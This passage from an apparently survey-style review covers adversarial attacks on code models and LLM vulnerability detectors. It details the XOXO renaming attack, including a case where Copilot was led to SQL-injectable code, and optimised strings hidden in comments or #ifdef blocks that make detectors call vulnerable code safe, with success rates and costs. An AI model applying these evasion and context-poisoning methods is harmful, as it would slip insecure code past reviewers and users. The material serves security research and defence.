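| Du and colleagues | MHM; four others | Clones, vulnerability, summaries | CodeBERT, CodeGPT, PLBART | 57.8%; 12.1% to 38.8% | Rules |
| Du and colleagues | BeamAttack; ALERT | Same three tasks | Same three models | 20.85% higher ASR (relative) | Renaming rules |
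| Tian and colleagues | CODA; CARROT, ALERT | Five classification tasks | CodeBERT, GraphCodeBERT, CodeT5 | 88.05% and 72.51% more faults | Rules |
| RNNS study | RNNS; MHM, ALERT | Six tasks | Three pre-trained models | 68.2%; 52.7%, 49.8% | Renaming rules |
| Nguyen and colleagues | GraphCodeAttack; CARROT, ALERT | Vulnerability, clones, authorship | CodeBERT, GraphCodeBERT | About 14 points higher than each | Inserted code never runs |
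| Huang and colleagues | ITGen; ALERT, BeamAttack | Classification and generation | Nine models | 47.98% and 69.70% higher ASR (apparently relative) | Renaming rules |
| Wen and colleagues | Genetic search; six other searches | Authorship, clones, classification, vulnerability | CodeBERT, GraphCodeBERT, CodeT5 | 49.3%; 38.0% to 46.1% | Renaming rules |
| Authorship study | ALERT; GPT-4's names | Authorship | Five pre-trained models | 72%; 21% | Renaming rules |
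| MIST study | MIST; MOAA, ALERT | Detecting machine-written code | CodeGPTSensor, GPTSniffer | 59.1%; 53.8%, 12.9% | Rules |
| Yang, He and colleagues | HogVul; ALERT, DIP | Vulnerability | CodeBERT, GraphCodeBERT, CodeT5 | 26.05 points higher | Rules |
| Jung and colleagues | AdvCodeGen; four older attacks | Vulnerability | Six detectors | 51.2%; 11.4% to 16.6% | Parser; unit tests on 160 other programs |
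| Duan and colleagues | Strike; CODA | Clones, vulnerability | CodeBERT, CodeGPT, CodeT5 | 35.5%; 24.6% (clones). 98.5%; 93.3% (vulnerability) | Static audit; execution for vulnerability only |
| Duan and colleagues | Strike; ALERT | Summaries | Same three models | 73.5%; 48.4% | Static audit |

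## Attacks on general-purpose large language models

Most of the victim models so far are fine-tuned classifiers that return a confidence score for every label. A general-purpose large language model usually returns text, such as "yes" or "no" when asked whether a function is vulnerable, which doesn't show how close it came to the other answer. The answer can also change from one run to the next, and the provider charges for every query.

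### What a text answer does to the search

In the `sum_positive` example, renaming `size` to `count` lowers the detector's confidence that the function is safe from 0.92 to 0.90. Suppose the detector is instead a language model that writes "safe" with these probabilities. At temperature 0, where the model always chooses its most probable next token, it writes "safe" for both versions, so the search gets no more information than it would with label-only access.

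At higher temperatures the model samples its answer according to the probabilities. A single run on each version gives almost no evidence of which has the lower probability, and random variation also produces false successes. This model labels the unedited function vulnerable in 8% of runs, so an attacker who tries 30 edits that have no effect has a 92% chance of seeing that answer at least once. To confirm a success, the attacker needs to run both the edited and unedited programs repeatedly and compare the results.

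Repeated runs can also replace the missing confidence score. If the model writes "safe" in 46 of 50 runs, the estimated confidence is 0.92. To tell two versions with true probabilities p₁ and p₂ apart, so that the difference is at least twice its standard error, each version needs about

n = 4 [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

runs. The table applies this to a greedy pass over 120 renamings, at an assumed price of a tenth of a cent per run.

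| True change in probability | Runs per version | Runs for 120 renamings | Cost per program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.92 to 0.80 | 65 | 7,800 | $8 |
| 0.92 to 0.86 | 216 | 25,900 | $26 |
| 0.92 to 0.90 | 1,636 | 196,000 | $196 |

An attacker can afford to detect large drops, but not the small ones that greedy and genetic searches accumulate. Running every candidate a few times and spending the remaining runs on the most promising could save money. Experiments are expensive even without a search. Li, Qi and colleagues (2025) spent $2,400 on queries to OpenAI's models for *Revisiting Pre-trained Language Models for Vulnerability Detection*, and a search would multiply such a bill by the number of queries per program.

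None of the attacks below estimates confidence by repeated sampling. They use token probabilities, a surrogate model, or no feedback at all.

### Token probabilities and Greedy Cayley Graph Search

Some providers return the probability of each token the model writes. *XOXO*, the 2025 study of attacks on coding assistants, turns these into one score for a whole answer,

α(c) = (1/|y|) Σ log p(y_t | c, y_<t),

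where c is the code in the prompt, y is the answer and |y| is its length in tokens. Dividing by the length keeps long answers from looking less confident just because they contain more tokens. An answer of four tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8, 0.95 and 0.7 scores −0.18, and a lower score means less confidence. The score measures how sure the model is of its exact wording, so it can also fall when the model hesitates between two correct solutions.

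The attack in this study exploits the way coding assistants automatically add code from the project to the prompt. A malicious contributor can rename something in a shared file and so affect the code that the assistant generates for a colleague. In a demonstration, renaming the variable `USE_RAW_QUERIES` to `RAW_QUERIES` made GitHub Copilot generate a database query vulnerable to SQL injection instead of the safe one it had generated before. GitHub has since addressed this case.

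Greedy Cayley Graph Search (GCGS) looks for such renamings in two phases:

1. **Shallow exploration.** Sample a set of single renamings. Apply each one to the original code, query the model and store the score. Stop if the model's output becomes wrong.
2. **Deep composition.** Sort the stored renamings from lowest score to highest. Starting from the original code, add them one at a time in that order, skipping any that conflict with an earlier one. Query the model after each addition and stop if the output becomes wrong.

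If both phases fail, the search samples more renamings and repeats them until it runs out of queries.

Suppose the unedited code gives a score of −0.20. Renaming `total` to `flag` gives −0.26, `data` to `buffer` −0.24, `total` to `score` −0.23, and `i` to `k` −0.21. The second phase combines `flag` with `buffer`, skips `score` because `total` already has a new name, and adds `k`. It relies on the assumption that renamings that lower confidence reinforce each other, and never checks whether an addition lowers the score further.

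A statistical test on pairs of renamings supports this assumption on average, with p-values below 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁰ for the open models, but it can't show that the assumption holds for every pair.

### XOXO's results by model and task

The experiments used three sets of Python problems. On HumanEval+ and MBPP+, an attack succeeded if a model that had solved a problem then wrote code that failed at least one test. On CWEval, the new code had to still pass every functional test but fail a security test. Each prompt contained three solved problems as context, and the models ran at temperature 0.

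GPT-4.1 returns token probabilities, so it could be attacked with GCGS. Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 does not, so the study attacked it with unguided search, which only tries single renamings. The table gives success rates for both methods.

| Victim | HumanEval+, unguided | HumanEval+, GCGS | MBPP+, unguided | MBPP+, GCGS | CWEval, unguided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 92.0% | – | 98.4% | – | 40.0% |
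| GPT-4.1 | – | 81.8% | – | 40.7% | – |
| Codestral 22B | 74.2% | 78.7% | 99.0% | 99.4% | 60.3% |
| DeepSeek Coder 6.7B | 88.4% | 90.7% | 99.6% | 99.9% | 64.4% |
| DeepSeek Coder 33B | 76.9% | 85.7% | 95.3% | 96.4% | 66.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 93.7% | 97.1% | 99.9% | 99.9% | 48.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 Coder 7B | 70.8% | 76.0% | 81.3% | 84.5% | 48.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B | 43.5% | 50.6% | 73.2% | 75.4% | 23.1% |

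Guiding the search with confidence scores made little difference. On the six open models, GCGS raised the success rate over unguided search by an average of 5.2 percentage points on HumanEval+ and 1.2 on MBPP+. Most of the attack's success comes from trying many names, which anyone who can check the model's output can do. Query costs ruled out comparing the two searches on GPT-4.1, so it is unknown whether guidance matters more there.

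On CWEval, GCGS succeeded on 50.0% of problems against GPT-4.1. But the reported percentages are consistent with a set of only 25 problems, of which GPT-4.1 initially solved 12 and Claude 10. The attacks would then have succeeded on six problems against GPT-4.1 and four against Claude. They averaged more than 4,000 queries per problem, compared with 75 to 233 for the same two models on the other tasks.

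In one of the GPT-4.1 cases, renaming a single parameter led the model to write insecure code. The task was to write a function that allows redirects only within a given domain. The model's original version checked that an address ended in a dot followed by the domain. After the attack renamed the parameter `results` to `adapter_mode` in an unrelated function, the model left out the dot, so the new version would accept `attackerswebsiteexample.com` as part of `example.com`.

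The study also attacked Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B at temperature 1.0. GCGS's success rate on HumanEval+ rose from 50.6% to 99.6%, and the average number of queries fell from 492 to 70. *XOXO* presents this as evidence that models are easier to attack at higher temperatures, but random variation could explain much of it. A model that fails a problem 5% of the time without any edit would have a 97% chance of failing at least once in 70 attempts. Submitting the unedited prompt equally often would separate the two effects. The same concern applies to a lesser extent to the Claude results, because Anthropic doesn't guarantee identical answers at temperature 0.

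GCGS compares more favorably with other attacks when the target is a small classifier. In clone detection, it succeeded on an average of 67% of programs across CodeBERT, GraphCodeBERT and CodeT5+, compared with 45% for RNNS, the best of four older attacks. In vulnerability detection, the averages were 95% and 82%.

Adding a stage that learns in advance which names work raised GCGS's success rates further, but this stage needed about 1 million to 1.7 million queries for each combination of model and task. At a tenth of a cent per query, that would cost about $1,000 to $1,700.

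### Searching on a surrogate

An attacker can avoid most queries to the victim model by searching on a surrogate model and reusing the result. DAMP's programs did not clearly transfer between small models. Interest in transfer to larger models is more recent, and *Consistent or Sensitive?* (2026), a study of tools that revise code, cites a 2024 paper on it, *Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models on Coding Tasks*. *Vulnerable Code Search* found that attacks transfer between code-search models and attributes this to the models' shared tendency to give more weight to matching words than to matching meaning.

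The most detailed results come from Sun, Oprea and Wong (2026), in *Syntax- and Compilation-Preserving Evasion of LLM Vulnerability Detectors*. They look for one string of characters that makes a detector call almost any vulnerable function safe. Their surrogate is Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, whose weights are public. The search uses gradients to choose which tokens of the string to replace, and tries to maximise

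J(σ) = (1/10) Σ [log p("benign" | x with σ) − log p("vulnerable" | x with σ)],

where σ is the string and the sum runs over ten vulnerable functions x. The string then stays fixed. The attacker can use it as a variable name, or put it in a comment, a disabled `#ifdef` block, the name of an unused macro, or a branch that never runs. Trying all five on a new function takes only five queries, and the attacker needs to see only the label.

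The table shows the share of correctly detected vulnerable functions that the detector classified as safe after each edit. The functions came from a set of 5,000 in C and C++.

| Detector | Variable name | Comment | `#ifdef` | Macro | Dead branch | Any of the five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 26.9% | 91.5% | 98.8% | 85.8% | 63.2% | 99.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 34.7% | 64.5% | 99.0% | 96.3% | 59.8% | 99.7% |
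| CodeAstra 7B | 4.7% | 78.6% | 42.6% | 75.5% | 72.1% | 95.0% |
| StarCoder2-15B | 1.3% | 4.0% | 0.2% | 86.8% | 1.6% | 87.7% |
| GPT-4o | 31.1% | 65.5% | 71.6% | 42.4% | 19.1% | 87.0% |
| GPT-5-mini | 10.6% | 18.3% | 28.1% | 21.6% | 17.6% | 44.0% |

The optimised string succeeded on 91.5% of functions, while random tokens in a comment succeeded on only 13.2% under the same conditions. This is strong evidence that an attack can transfer to a closed model. The evidence from renaming is less convincing, since random names succeeded on 7% to 30% of functions, depending on the detector.

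A simple defence is to strip comments and preprocessor lines before the detector reads the code, which blocks three of the five edits completely. Together, the other two could fool GPT-4o on at most about 50% of functions and GPT-5-mini on 28%, even if they never worked on the same function. These limits assume that stripping those lines doesn't otherwise change the detector's answers, which it sometimes did in the study.

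Some of GPT-5-mini's changed answers may be random, because its interface doesn't let users set the temperature. If it switched its answer 10% of the time without any edit, its answer would change at least once in five attempts for 41% of functions, close to the 44.0% in the table. But the study also edited safe functions, and every one that a detector had labeled safe kept that label. This would be unlikely if GPT-5-mini's answers varied that much.

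Larger surrogates also worked better against Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. Names optimised on models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters succeeded on 6% to 7% of functions, compared with 26.9% for the 14-billion-parameter surrogate. Optimising on the victim itself raised this to 92.6%, but took about 20 hours on a high-end graphics processor for each kind of edit. Against GPT-5-mini, a larger surrogate raised the success rate for renaming only from 10.6% to 13.4%.

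As with small classifiers, the results are harder to interpret because the victim models are weak. GPT-4o found only 46% of the vulnerable functions before any edit. GPT-5-mini found 74%, but also flagged 54% of safe functions as vulnerable. Li and colleagues found that prompted models averaged at most 63% accuracy over vulnerable and safe functions, compared with 50% for guessing.

### Are larger models easier to fool?

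*Reassessing Code Authorship Attribution in the Era of Language Models* found that larger models were easier to fool. All the victim models were fine-tuned to identify a program's author, so even the largest, with seven billion parameters, is a classifier. GPT-4o rewrote each program according to 28 prompts, which asked for changes such as converting loops or removing comments, without feedback from the victim model.

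The study checked the rewrites' behaviour by submitting them to LeetCode, a programming practice site that runs solutions on its own tests. LeetCode accepted only 41.85% of the 114,016 rewrites. GPT-4o-mini did far better in AdvCodeGen's tests. Part of the difference may come from prompts that change a function's parameters, because LeetCode may then be unable to call the function. A parser also removed rewrites that left out the requested edit or made others, leaving 35,498.

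The table shows how often these rewrites changed a correct answer. The last column covers only programs that all six models with an entry had originally attributed correctly.

| Victim | Parameters | Success rate | On the same programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | 125 million | 17.83% | 13.40% |
| CodeBERT, contrastive version | 125 million | 15.72% | 10.96% |
| GraphCodeBERT | 125 million | 17.92% | 11.77% |
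| GraphCodeBERT, contrastive version | 125 million | 16.64% | 11.22% |
| UniXcoder | 223 million | 25.42% | 16.05% |
| DeepSeek-Coder | 1.3 billion | 28.74% | 19.20% |
| Code Llama | 7 billion | 56.57% | – |

The study's explanation is that the smaller models spread their attention over many kinds of token, while the larger ones depend heavily on a few, such as keywords or identifiers, so editing those does more damage. However, Code Llama is a poor test of the effect of size because the researchers had only enough memory to train 0.24% of its parameters. The other two larger models also differ from the small ones in architecture and training.

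In the *XOXO* experiments, by contrast, larger models resisted attacks better than smaller ones from the same family. This held on HumanEval+ and MBPP+ for both Qwen 2.5 Coder (32B against 7B) and DeepSeek Coder (33B against 6.7B). Comparisons within a family hold more factors constant, but these ones tested writing code rather than classifying it. Size alone is therefore a poor guide to how easily an attack will succeed.

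ALERT's renamings succeeded far more often than GPT-4o's in the authorship study, but that comparison covers only the five smallest models. According to the study, ALERT can't attack DeepSeek-Coder or Code Llama because neither was trained to fill in masked tokens. That seems to be a limit of the implementation. A separate network such as CodeBERT can supply the replacement names, and Duan and colleagues ran ALERT against CodeGPT, which also predicts only the next token.

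### Fixed edits without a search

Li and colleagues tested vulnerability detectors on edited code without searching for the most damaging edits. They applied four fixed transformations to 23,144 C and C++ functions, changing one place at a time, which produced 48,182 edited versions.

Negating a condition and swapping its two branches lowered performance the most, by an average of 15.8%. Splitting a compound condition into separate branches lowered it by only 1.3%, and reversing comparisons and converting loops had effects in between. The performance of UniXcoder, which had contrastive pre-training, fell by an average of just 0.1% across all four transformations.

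Like other average drops, these can't be converted into attack success rates, and a function with many branches is counted many times. The study also replaced every variable name, parameter and string with a neutral placeholder, which lowered performance by only 1%. Evidently, detectors can work without informative names, but deliberately misleading names can still cause errors.

Formatting had a larger effect on one detector, PDBERT, which was trained to recognise dependencies in code. Removing line breaks lowered its performance by 6.9%. This makes it more plausible that some of AdvCodeGen's success came from changes in layout.

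### How current are the victims?

Duan and colleagues tested Strike on two newer code models, StarCoderBase-1B (2023) and Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B (2024). Strike succeeded more often than CODA on both and took less than half the time. But both models are small and were fine-tuned for a yes-or-no task, and Strike had access to their confidence scores, so the test did not involve the difficulties of attacking a model through its text answers.

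The newest victim model in these studies is GPT-5-mini (August 2025), followed by GPT-4.1 (April 2025) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 (October 2024). None of the studies attacks a leading model of late 2026. GPT-5-mini is the only reasoning model among the victims, and Li and colleagues tested it only on unedited code, so only Sun and colleagues provide evidence on attacks against reasoning models.

None of the victim models in these experiments could run code before answering. An agent that wrote and ran its own tests might catch many of the bugs in the HumanEval+ and MBPP+ experiments, but it would be less likely to catch the faulty redirect check, which passes every functional test and fails only on a hostile address.
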